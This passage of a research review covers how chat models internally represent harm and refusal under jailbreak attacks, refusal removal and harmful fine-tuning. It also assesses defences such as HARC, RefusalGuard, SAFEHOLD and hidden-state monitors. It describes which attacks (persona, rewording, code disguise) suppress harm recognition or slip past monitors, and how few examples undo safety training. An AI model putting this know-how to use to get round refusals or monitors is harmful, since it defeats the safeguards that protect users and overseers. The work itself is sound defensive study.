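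Some information about harm therefore remained, but much less than Zhou and colleagues' scores suggest. Even 80% accuracy may overstate what the model recognised, since the harmful and harmless versions still differed in their dangerous words. The probes were also trained on disguised prompts, so they may have used information that the model does not use when it refuses a plain request. On the other hand, AdvBench has only 520 requests and Zhang and colleagues trained on 10% of the prompts, at most 104, so more training data might have raised the accuracy.

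### How far the harm signal falls

A probe's accuracy shows whether the harm signal can still be read, but not whether it has weakened. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery, 2024) measured the signal's strength in Vicuna 7B and 13B, Qwen1.5 14B and MPT 7B. The researchers collected 25 types of attack and 352 harmful questions, then focused on the types that worked well on each model. They computed a harm direction by subtracting the mean hidden state for harmless rewrites, which kept most of the words, from the mean for the harmful questions. For each successful attack, they measured the cosine similarity between this direction and the hidden state at the end of the instruction.

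In most of the models, successful attacks lowered the cosine well below its value for the same kind of question asked without an attack. The drop was largest in Vicuna 13B and smallest in MPT 7B. This is consistent with the 2023 result for Vicuna, because a signal can weaken considerably and still fall on the harmful side of a cutoff.

Attacks that lowered the harm signal more were not clearly more successful. The largest drops tended to come from two types of attack that bury the request among unrelated writing tasks. In Vicuna 13B, one of these worked on only 33% of the questions, while a role-play attack worked on 97%. In Qwen, another role-play attack seemed to lower the signal less but succeeded 97% of the time. If attacks worked only by hiding harm, we would expect a closer relationship between the drop in the signal and the success rate. Ball and colleagues suggest that a model may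 also recognise the harm without this triggering a refusal, or follow the prompt's other instructions despite recognising it.

Ball and colleagues' main measurement may also have captured refusal. They took it at the tag that closes the instruction, where Zhao and colleagues found that hidden states group by the model's behaviour. Ball and colleagues analysed only successful attacks, so any refusal component in their direction would probably be low whether or not the model had recognised harm. When they repeated the analysis with a direction averaged over all the tokens in the question, the conclusions were similar, but the drops were smaller in every model except MPT.

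A falling cosine can also be misleading because it depends on the length of the whole hidden state:

cos(v, h) = v·h / (‖v‖ ‖h‖).

Suppose a hidden state h has a component of 3 along the harm direction v and a component of 4 at right angles to it. The length of h is 5, and its cosine with v is 0.6. If an attack adds a component of 12 at right angles to both, the length becomes 13 and the cosine falls to 0.23, although the component along v is still 3. Long and unusual prompts could easily have this effect. The drop may still matter, because these models rescale hidden states before each layer processes them, which shrinks the harm component along with everything else.

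Different types of attack seem to have something in common. For each type, Ball and colleagues averaged the change in the model's hidden states between the plain and adversarial versions of a question. Subtracting one type's average change while the model ran also blocked most attacks of other types. The average success rate fell from 100% to 14% or less, compared with 57% to 71% when they subtracted a random direction. The shared component could be a loss of the harm signal, a loss of the refusal signal or a stronger tendency to follow instructions.

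### Separating harm from refusal

Chua and colleagues measured harm and refusal separately before designing HARC, a training method that links the two. They used the two token positions described earlier to test three types of attack: asking the model to adopt a persona, rewording the request, and disguising it as code. The table describes successful attacks on Llama 3.1 8B.

| Type of attack | Harm signal before the answer | Refusal signal before the answer | Harm signal during the answer |
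|---|---|---|---|
| Persona | high | low | strong |
| Rewording | lower than for harmless prompts | high | strong |
| Code disguise | close to harmless prompts | close to harmless prompts | moderate |

The persona attack is the clearest case of a model that represents a request as harmful but does not refuse it. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* gives some support for this pattern. Zhao and colleagues found that adversarial prompts generally suppressed the refusal signal, while the harm signal stayed high for some types of adversarial prompt.

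The result for reworded requests is harder to interpret. The refusal signal was high, yet the model answered, so a high signal isn't enough to produce a refusal. The harm signal was negative. Dilution by other content can't explain this, because it moves a cosine towards zero without changing its sign. Chua and colleagues suggest that the model treats the reworded requests as educational or safety-minded questions.

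Wording is at least as likely an explanation. The negative reading was strongest in the first few layers and the last few, and little of a request's meaning has been processed by the first few. The harm direction came from comparing blunt AdvBench instructions with conversational prompts from UltraChat, so rewriting a harmful request in a conversational style could be enough to make it score as harmless.

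The three-way pattern was also less distinct in Qwen2.5 7B. Persona and rewording attacks both left moderate to high readings on both directions, while the readings for code-disguised requests again overlapped with those for harmless ones. The signal an attack lowers therefore depends on both the attack and the model. The code disguise gave the most consistent result and is the study's best evidence that an attack can keep a model from representing a request as harmful before it answers.

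### While the model is writing

A model that misses the harm in a request could still detect it in its own answer. To test this, Chua and colleagues averaged hidden states over the first 32 tokens of harmful answers and subtracted the same average for harmless answers, which gave a direction representing harm. During persona and rewording attacks, the model's answers scored about as high on this direction as harmful answers to plain requests. Answers to code-disguised requests scored lower but were still distinguishable from harmless ones. Chua and colleagues conclude that the models recognise harmful content while writing it, even when they failed to recognise that the request was harmful.

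Zhang, Liu and colleagues found that harmful and harmless answers became harder to tell apart as harmful text accumulated. In the abstract of the 2026 conference version, they call this fading distinction a fundamental cause of both successful attacks and unnecessary refusals. The two findings look contradictory, but the measurements differed in several ways.

| | Chua and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
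|---|---|---|
| Harmless answers used for comparison | answers to ordinary requests | answers to harmless requests in the same adversarial format |
| What they fitted | one harm direction per layer, from the first 32 answer tokens | a separate linear probe for each token position and layer |
| What they reported | signal strength at the token where each type of prompt peaked | probe accuracy along the answer |

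Chua and colleagues' main plot shows how high the signal gets but not how long it lasts. If the signal rose early in an answer and then declined, their method would record the peak, while Zhang and colleagues' method would record the decline.

The choice of harmless answers matters most for code disguises. An answer written as code differs from an ordinary harmless answer in format as well as content, so the moderate signal that Chua and colleagues measured could partly reflect the format. Zhang and colleagues avoided this by using the same disguise for harmful and harmless answers. In their example of a code-disguised answer, about the first 187 tokens mostly set up the program and repeat the task, and the practical instructions come later. A direction fitted to the first 32 tokens of ordinary answers may not work well on such text.

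Probes may be less accurate at later tokens of a harmful answer because the text there is less distinctive, rather than because the model no longer represents the answer as harmful. The openings of harmful answers often restate the request, which makes them easy to recognise, while later tokens may belong to phrases such as "gather information" that could also appear in a harmless answer. Testing a probe that combines many tokens on both early and late parts of the same answers would help to separate these explanations.

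Even a strong harm signal may come too late to stop the answer. Zhang and colleagues calculated the probability of each token in prewritten harmful answers, given the tokens before it. The first token was the least likely, and the probability rose sharply after it. From the second token to the eighth, the chat version of Llama 3 8B assigned the harmful text about the same probability as the base model did, and sometimes a higher one. Safety training had apparently taught the model to avoid starting such an answer, but not to abandon one already begun. Zhang and colleagues suspect that its training data contained few examples of a harmful opening followed by a safe continuation.

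### When someone changes the model

Adversarial prompts change the text a model reads. Editing or retraining the model can remove refusal without changing the request, so there is less reason to expect the harm signal to disappear.

Llorente-Saguer compared four small chat models with versions from which other developers had removed refusal. AUROC for the optimised direction differed by no more than 0.003 between the two models in each pair. The next table uses the simpler difference-of-means direction at the layer chosen for the base model, and again shows detection at a 1% false-alarm rate.

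| Family | AUROC, chat | AUROC, refusal-removed | Detection, chat | Detection, refusal-removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 0.975 | 0.961 | 0.643 | 0.510 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.987 | 0.984 | 0.821 | 0.785 |
| Llama 3.2 | 0.988 | 0.988 | 0.827 | 0.702 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.979 | 0.977 | 0.751 | 0.712 |

AUROC barely changed except in Qwen2.5, but detection fell by 0.04 to 0.13 in all four families. Removing refusal may have weakened the signal slightly, although choosing the layer separately for each model might recover some of the loss. Most of the harmful requests remained easy to detect.

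The angle between the harm and refusal directions helps explain why so much remained. In the chat models, the harm direction taken from all the tokens of a request lay about 73 degrees from the refusal direction taken at the end of the template. Removing the harm direction's component along the refusal direction therefore leaves sin 73°, or about 96%, of its length.

Harm probably stayed readable after refusal was removed because the removal targeted a different direction. The signal doesn't seem to have survived by being spread over many directions, because the mean AUROC in the chat models fell to 0.598 when Llorente-Saguer removed the harm direction itself from the stored activations and fitted a new one.

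However, these tests used plainly worded prompts, and a probe that responded only to vocabulary would also keep working after refusal was removed. The results show that information separating the two groups remains in the model, but not that the refusal-removed model still treats the requests as harmful.

Zhao and colleagues found that the harm signal also survived in models fine-tuned to accept harmful requests. They report on their project page that the refusal signal survived too, which is more surprising because the models no longer refused. Fine-tuning may have left both signals in place and changed how later layers turn them into words. That would fit the behaviour of Yong and Bach's reasoning models, which answered most harmful requests but still labelled nearly all of them unsafe when asked.

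### Traces of earlier training

Models that refuse equally often can differ in how easily they lose that behaviour. In *DANGERLENS*, Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of Qwen1.5 models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters. One model in each pair received safety training on 1,000 examples. The other first learned to comply with 1,000 harmful requests and then received the same safety training. Both ended up with attack success rates close to zero on HarmBench.

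When the researchers then gave both models the same further harmful training, the one that had already undergone harmful training began complying sooner at all three model sizes. The earlier training had left some effect that was not visible in the matched refusal rates.

Yang and colleagues looked for this effect before the further training by converting hidden states into vocabulary words at four points in each model's answer. They kept the 20 highest-scoring words at each point. A language-model judge then counted those that named a harmful goal or a means of achieving it, such as "phishing" for a request about deception. The judge saw the request and the word but not which model had produced it. Human annotators checked the judge's relevance ratings and confirmed 107 of 110 explicit hazard terms.

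Models with the harmful history had more of these words on average at every size. The gap was near zero in the first layer and larger in the middle and later ones. Even the largest average gap, in the 4B model, was only 0.106 words per list of 20, or about one extra word in every nine or ten lists. The gap in that model peaked at 0.255, near the middle.

The words also don't show whether the model was likely to help. A model about to write that it can't assist with phishing needs the word "phishing" too, and the judge did not see the answer. Each model was writing its own answer, so differences in how the two refused could have affected the count. The model with the harmful history had also seen 1,000 more examples on these subjects, so some of the gap could come from familiarity with the topic.

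In one case, the 4B model refused a request while "phishing" appeared among its internal words. After 200 harmful examples, it used the word in an unsafe answer to the same request. This doesn't show that the internal words made the model easier to retrain, since the harmful history could have caused both the words and the ease of retraining. Yang and colleagues do establish that safety training can restore refusal without undoing the effects of earlier training.

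### Disabled refusal and evaded recognition

Edited weights, harmful fine-tuning and some persona attacks can make a model comply while its hidden states still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. But when a request is disguised, the model has to infer what the user wants before any harm signal can form. Chua and colleagues acknowledge that an attack might suppress the signal for both the request and the answer, so that the model treats both as harmless. A monitor that relied on that signal would then fail along with refusal.

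Most of the evidence on adversarial prompts is correlational, so an attack may lower the harm signal but succeed for some other reason. One test is to restore the signal during an attack and see whether the model refuses again. Zou and colleagues came close to this in 2023 with conditional steering, which strengthened Vicuna's existing classification and restored most of its refusals under automatically generated attacks. For those prompts, the harm signal had apparently been too weak to trigger refusal, although the direction they used for steering may also have represented refusal itself.

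A more decisive version would use a harm direction that passes the reply inversion test, with random directions of the same length as a control. Code-disguised requests would be the most useful to try. If restoring the harm signal made the model refuse these requests, and equally strong random changes did not, the loss of that signal would be a likely cause of the model's compliance.

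## Using the harm signal to make refusal more robust

If chat models recognise harm in some requests they don't refuse, developers can train them to refuse more reliably when they recognise harm, or leave them unchanged and have a separate monitor look for the harm signal in their hidden states. Both approaches depend on that signal, so neither should help much with requests disguised as code, which Chua and colleagues found barely register as harmful before the model answers.

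### How HARC trains the link

HARC, developed at Microsoft with researchers from Tsinghua and Southeast universities, is a fine-tuning method for chat models. It uses LoRA, which freezes a model's weights and trains small matrices added to them. In Llama 3.1 8B, these matrices make up about 1% of the parameters.

HARC starts training with four directions at each layer, with separate harm and refusal directions for the request and for the first 32 tokens of the answer. It works on the layers where the harm and refusal directions differ most while each concept's request and answer directions still agree. The number of layers rises from two to four over the first 1,000 steps.

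For each request, HARC measures how strongly the two signals are present:

p_harm = cos(h at the last request token, v_harm)
p_ref = cos(h at the template token before the answer, v_ref).

If the request is harmful, both should be high, so the loss is

L = max(0, m − p_harm) + max(0, m − p_ref), with m = 0.5.

This is called a hinge loss because each term falls to zero once its signal reaches the margin m. If m = 0.5 and a persona prompt gives p_harm = 0.4 and p_ref = −0.1, the loss is 0.1 + 0.6 = 0.7, most of it from the missing refusal signal. For a harmless request the loss is max(0, p_harm) + max(0, p_ref), which penalises any positive signal. HARC applies the same losses to the average hidden state over the first 32 answer tokens, to catch cases where the harm signal appears only after the model starts writing.

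Two further terms act on the model's output. One trains it to write a refusal when the request is harmful. The other protects general ability by comparing the tuned model's next-token probabilities on harmless conversations with the original model's:

KL = Σ p_original(t) · log[p_original(t) / p_tuned(t)], summed over possible next tokens t.

This is zero when the two models agree exactly. Chua and colleagues weight it ten times as heavily as each of the other terms.

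As training changes the hidden states, the original directions stop matching them. Every 200 steps, HARC therefore computes new directions, mixes 30% of each with 70% of the old one, and rescales the result to length 1.

Despite the method's name, the hinge loss doesn't tie the harm signal to the refusal signal. Each has its own term, so the model can lower the loss by strengthening them separately. Chua and colleagues acknowledge that the coupling is indirect, but as evidence for it they show that the harm and refusal directions became more similar in the trained layers and later layers. That would also happen if both directions had come to reflect the same expected refusal, so it doesn't establish that recognising harm now causes the model to refuse.

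### What HARC achieved

Chua and colleagues tested four types of adversarial prompt, with 100 harmful requests for each. The table shows the average result and the share of XSTest's harmless but alarming questions that each model refused.

| Chat model | Attack score, before | Attack score, after | XSTest refusals, before | XSTest refusals, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.430 | 0.092 | 10.9% | 3.5% |
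| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.632 | 0.133 | 9.1% | 2.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.618 | 0.064 | 4.8% | 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.523 | 0.148 | 0.4% | 3.5% |

The score fell by a factor of 4.67 in the smaller Llama and 4.75 in the smaller Qwen. Average performance on five tests of general ability changed little. The largest change was a drop from 0.798 to 0.785 in Qwen2.5 72B.

The paper calls the score an attack success rate, but its appendix defines it as (average grade − 1)/4, where GPT-4o graded each answer from 1 to 5. A score of 0.25 could mean that a quarter of the answers were fully harmful and the rest were refusals, or that every answer got a 2, the grade for general or theoretical information that doesn't endorse the request. The large drops are real improvements, but a score of 0.092 doesn't mean that 9.2% of attacks succeeded.

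Over-refusal fell in the two smaller models but rose in both larger ones. On a second benchmark, CoCoNot, Qwen2.5 72B's refusal rate rose from 2.7% to 14.8%.

An experiment that adds the training terms one at a time shows which ones produce the gains. It includes scores for three of the four attack types.

| Training | Llama 3.1 8B: attack score | Llama 3.1 8B: XSTest refusals | Qwen2.5 7B: attack score | Qwen2.5 7B: XSTest refusals |
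|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.492 | 10.9% | 0.631 | 9.1% |
| Refusal text only | 0.180 | 23.9% | 0.312 | 33.9% |
| Refusal text and KL | 0.233 | 6.5% | 0.400 | 9.6% |
| Also hinge loss on the request | 0.120 | 3.9% | 0.147 | 5.7% |
| Also hinge loss on the answer | 0.113 | 7.8% | 0.217 | 10.4% |
| Full HARC (both hinge losses) | 0.120 | 3.5% | 0.173 | 2.6% |

Ordinary refusal training with the KL term accounts for about 70% of the improvement in Llama and half of it in Qwen. The hinge losses account for the rest, and using both gives the fewest unnecessary refusals, though not the lowest attack scores. None of these versions replaced the harm and refusal directions with random ones, so we can't tell how much of the extra gain depends on having found the right directions.

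HARC still compares well with other defences, because several of them gain robustness by refusing too many harmless requests. On Llama 3.1 8B, DPO reached a lower attack score of 0.067 but refused 49% of the harmless XSTest questions. RepBend, which reshapes hidden states more broadly, scored 0.078 and refused 88%. Running DPO after HARC cut the Llama score to 0.015 but raised the Qwen score from 0.133 to 0.260, so the combination isn't reliably better.

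Code-disguised requests remained the hardest. Their score fell only from 0.350 to 0.290 in Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.417 to 0.340 in Qwen2.5 7B. Chua and colleagues suggest that the hinge loss has almost no gradient for these requests, because their hidden states lie nearly at right angles to both directions. The formula implies the opposite. The gradient of cos(h, v) with respect to h has length

√(1 − cos²(h, v)) / ‖h‖,

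which for a given ‖h‖ is largest when h and v are at right angles. A likelier cause is that the training data contained few such disguises, so the loss rarely had a chance to act on them. If so, adding disguised requests to the training data should help.

HARC is a defence against people who can only write prompts. Chua and colleagues returned the protected Llama model to its original behaviour by fine-tuning it on about 160 harmful examples, roughly as few as it takes to undo ordinary refusal training. Circuit Breakers, an earlier method that changes more of the hidden state, gave partial protection up to about 400 examples. They attribute the difference to how little of the hidden state HARC changes, which preserves the model's other abilities but leaves less for an attacker to undo. They didn't test HARC against attackers who know how it works and write prompts to get around it.

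### Protecting refusal during fine-tuning

When companies let customers fine-tune a model, the customers can undo its refusal behavior, by accident or on purpose, through the data they supply. *RefusalGuard* (Asif and Mohammadi Amiri, 2026) tries to prevent this by keeping fine-tuning from changing the part of the hidden state that controls refusal.

RefusalGuard freezes the model and learns small edits to its hidden states. If δ is an edit and P keeps only the part of it that lies along the model's refusal directions, the training loss is

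L = L_task + λ‖Pδ‖².

Suppose hidden states had two entries and refusal depended only on the first. Changing a hidden state by (0, 5) would carry no penalty, while an equally large change of (3, 4) would carry a penalty of 3²λ = 9λ. The model can therefore learn the customer's task with the smallest penalty by leaving refusal unchanged.

The main test was an attempt to break refusal with just ten harmful training examples. The table compares RefusalGuard with ordinary LoRA fine-tuning on Llama 3.1 8B. The last two columns appear to give the share of answers graded 5, the highest harmfulness grade.

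| Benchmark | Attack success, LoRA | Attack success, RefusalGuard | Graded 5, LoRA | Graded 5, RefusalGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 70.5% | 0.9% | 67.0% | 21.0% |
| DirectHarm4 | 69.0% | 2.0% | 65.5% | 33.0% |
| JailbreakBench | 75.0% | 1.8% | 69.0% | 23.0% |

The two measures give different results. Attack success and the refusal rate add up to 100% on every benchmark, so an attack seems to count as a failure whenever the answer is classed as a refusal. Yet between a fifth and a third of RefusalGuard's answers got the worst possible grade. The average grade on AdvBench was 1.85, almost exactly what it would be if 21% of answers scored 5 and the rest scored 1. Some answers must therefore have been both classed as refusals and graded highly harmful. By the stricter measure, RefusalGuard removes about half to two-thirds of the harm, which is substantial but far from the near-total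 protection that the attack success rates suggest.

Editing hidden states without the penalty also quickly damaged refusal, so the penalty itself seems to matter. The drawback is that after the same harmful training, Llama did worse with RefusalGuard than with LoRA on all three tests of general ability, scoring 67% rather than 76% on a set of school maths problems.

### Refusals that turn into compliance

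A model can open its answer with a refusal and then help anyway. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens after fine-tuning a Qwen2.5 coding model on 300 harmful examples about cyberattacks. For 32 of 110 harmful requests, the model assigned a probability of at least 0.9 to opening with a refusal. In 22 of those 32 cases, it began with a refusal and then wrote harmful content.

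Tian and colleagues also checked whether harmful fine-tuning erases the harm signal. Three models fine-tuned on 300 general harmful examples complied with 97% to 98% of the cyber-related requests in HarmBench. Linear probes on the last token of the prompt still separated harmful from harmless requests with an AUROC above 0.97 in the late layers, about as well as before. The probes were trained and tested on one collection of prompts, so wording may account for part of the score. Each fine-tuned model also got newly trained probes, so the result shows that the information remained, but not that the model still held it in the same form.

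Their defence, SAFEHOLD, therefore protects the whole refusal and not just its opening. Before a customer's training begins, the provider records how the original model would start its answer to eight harmful requests. Training then minimises

L = L_customer + 0.6 · L_start + 1.0 · L_refusal.

L_start is the KL divergence between the model's current first-token probabilities on those eight requests and the recorded probabilities. L_refusal is the average −log p over the tokens of a fixed refusal. The provider applies both terms at every update, whatever the customer's data contains.

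Tian and colleagues fine-tuned five models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on 300 harmful examples and tested them on three sets of requests for malicious code. The average attack success rate was 95.08% without a defence and 23.05% with SAFEHOLD. Protecting only the start gave 71.91%, and supervising only the refusal text gave 43.34%. Protecting the start but supervising only the first token of the refusal gave 61.68%, so supervising the later tokens greatly reduces attack success.

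The original models had an average attack success rate of 52.03% on these benchmarks, so SAFEHOLD's eight requests served as new refusal training as well as preserving existing behaviour. With SAFEHOLD, over-refusal on XSTest averaged 2.73%, compared with 4.34% for the original models, and scores on a test of ordinary programming rose. The original models are a safer comparison than the undefended models, which oddly fully refused 59% of XSTest's harmless questions even though their training had taught them to comply.

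SAFEHOLD may be hard to tune. In DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B, the average attack success rate was 35% at the default weight for L_refusal, but 70% when the researchers halved that weight and 59% when they doubled it. They used the same random seed for each version, so some of this variation may be due to chance.

RefusalGuard and SAFEHOLD both assume that the defender runs the training. They suit a company that accepts customers' data and fine-tunes on its own servers.

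### Monitors that read hidden states

A monitor can use the harm signal without changing the model. Zhao and colleagues, who separated the harm and refusal directions, built a monitor called Latent Guard that classifies requests from the harm representation at the request's last token. On Qwen2, it caught 75% of harmful requests rewritten to sound persuasive, while Llama Guard 3, a separate 8B model that Meta trained to classify unsafe text, caught 17.8%. Reading hidden states should help most in cases like this, because persuasive wording can hide harm from a text classifier while leaving the chat model's own harm signal in place.

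Other probes are more flexible than a weighted sum, but less simple. Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi (2026), in *Safety Beyond the Interface*, trained a six-layer neural network on the final-layer hidden state of Llama 3.1 8B at the last token. The probe has 12.6 million parameters, about 0.16% of the language model's size, and runs in under a millisecond. Its F1 scores were 99.1% on WildJailbreak, 82.7% on BeaverTails and 83.5% on AEGIS 2.0.

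Khatri and colleagues used only the plainly worded part of WildJailbreak, so their result on it doesn't show how well the probe handles adversarial prompts. On AEGIS 2.0, the probe beat two larger safety classifiers, WildGuard (81.9%) and Llama Guard 3 (77.3%). But they trained it on each benchmark's own training data and took the other classifiers' scores from earlier papers, which gives the probe an advantage. They also conclude that safety information in Llama is linearly separable. The probe's accuracy isn't evidence of that, because the probe is a six-layer network and can learn curved boundaries.

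Anthropic and Google DeepMind both put probes into production in early 2026. Khatri and colleagues cite Anthropic's system, Constitutional Classifiers++, as evidence that small probes on activations can match external classifiers with a fortieth of the compute. Probes need less compute because they reuse activations that the language model has already computed while processing the text.

### The cost of false alarms

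A monitor for a public service must flag very few harmless requests, and AUROC is a poor measure of whether it can. Llorente-Saguer ran several detectors on the same plainly worded prompts and measured how many harmful requests each caught while flagging 1% of the harmless ones.

| Detector | AUROC | Detection at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard (7B) | 0.998 | 99.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 0.994 | 93.2% |
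| Optimised direction (average of 12 small models) | 0.982 | 79.7% |
| Difference of means (average of 12 small models) | 0.975 | 70.6% |
| Latent Guard | 0.959 | 57.6% |
| ShieldGemma (9B) | 0.939 | 30.4% |

The optimised direction's AUROC is only 0.007 higher than that of the difference of means, but it catches 9 percentage points more of the harmful requests. The earlier formula for converting the separation σ into an AUROC has a counterpart that shows why small differences matter so much here:

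detection at 1% false alarms = Φ(σ − 2.33).

If the scores are normally distributed with equal spread, raising AUROC from 0.939 to 0.994 increases detection from 44% to 89% at a 1% false-positive rate. Actual detection can be lower than the formula predicts, as it is for ShieldGemma, if a few harmless prompts score very high. ShieldGemma did worst when the harmless prompts came from XSTest, catching between 14.5% and 30.5% of the harmful requests, depending on their source.

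Latent Guard was far better than Llama Guard 3 on persuasive requests but far worse on plain ones, so a service could reasonably run both.

Even a 1% false alarm rate can be too high. Suppose a service receives a million requests, of which 1,000 are harmful. A monitor that catches 79.7% of these and flags 1% of the rest would raise 797 correct alarms and 9,990 false ones, so only about 7% of its alarms would be correct. It would be better to pass the flagged requests to a slower, more accurate classifier than to block them all. That classifier would need to check only about 1.1% of the traffic.

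Reading a different token can also improve detection. In four small chat models, Llorente-Saguer got an average detection rate of 90.8% from the last token of the chat template, compared with 81.3% from the largest values across the tokens of the bare request. This gain may not hold under attack, because a probe at that token may partly be predicting refusal. If so, it would work worst on harmful requests that get past refusal, which are the ones a monitor is meant to catch.

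### New kinds of request

Probes that learn the wording of one dataset can fail on another, as the earlier tests of dataset shortcuts showed. Llorente-Saguer's direction transferred well to unseen collections, but all the requests were in English and plainly worded. Khatri and colleagues did not test their probe beyond the dataset it was trained on. Broader training data helps, but a provider would still need to test a probe on its own traffic, including long conversations and other languages.

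A monitor that reads the answer as well as the request should catch some of the code-disguised requests that a request-only monitor misses, because part of the harm signal returns while the model writes. It could stop such an answer partway through, but the user would already have seen the beginning unless the provider briefly delayed the text.

### Steering against unnecessary refusals

Developers may also want to use these directions to make a model refuse less, since unnecessary refusals annoy users. Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, tested five steering methods for this on four chat models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Most of the methods made the models answer more of the harmless requests that sound alarming. In the main experiments, the examples also included refusals of harmful requests, so that the steered models would keep refusing those requests.

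Steering mostly preserved safety on plainly worded harmful requests. Llama 3.1 8B started with a safety score of 0.97 out of 1, and the five steering methods changed it by between −0.10 and +0.01. When the researchers put adversarial text before the same kind of request, the score was 0.55 without steering, and steering lowered it by 0.19 to 0.30, or 35% to 55%. Testing only plain requests would therefore have missed most of the damage. The other three models also became easier to attack, though by less.

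For example, suppose a model refuses any request that scores above 0 on some direction. A plainly harmful request scores 5, while a harmless question about killing a Python process and a disguised harmful request both score 1. Subtracting 2 from every score makes the model answer the harmless question and still refuse the plainly harmful request, but it also makes the model answer the disguised one. Goyal and Daumé found signs of this in Qwen2.5 7B, where adversarial text moved harmful requests much closer to harmless ones in a two-dimensional plot.

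They suggest that tuning the steering on adversarial prompts might help but might not carry over to new attacks. The trade-off may be avoidable, since HARC reduced both unnecessary refusals and successful attacks in the two smaller models. HARC trains the model to treat harmful and harmless requests differently, whereas ordinary steering shifts them all in the same direction. But over-refusal rose in the 70B and 72B models, which suggests that this doesn't always work.

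### When the user holds the weights

Anyone who has downloaded the model can avoid all of these defences. They can run it without a monitor, fine-tune it without SAFEHOLD or RefusalGuard, or undo HARC with a small set of harmful examples. Chua and colleagues therefore recommend HARC for models that users can reach only through a company's interface.

Many people use open-weight models that way, through a company that hosts them, where the defences can still work. A host could even monitor a model after a customer has removed its refusals, because the harm signal seems to remain. But the host would need to retest its probe after each customer's fine-tuning, and probably retrain it, because the harm direction can shift. In the five models that Tian and colleagues studied, harmful fine-tuning rotated it by an average of 54 degrees without a defence and 20 degrees with SAFEHOLD.
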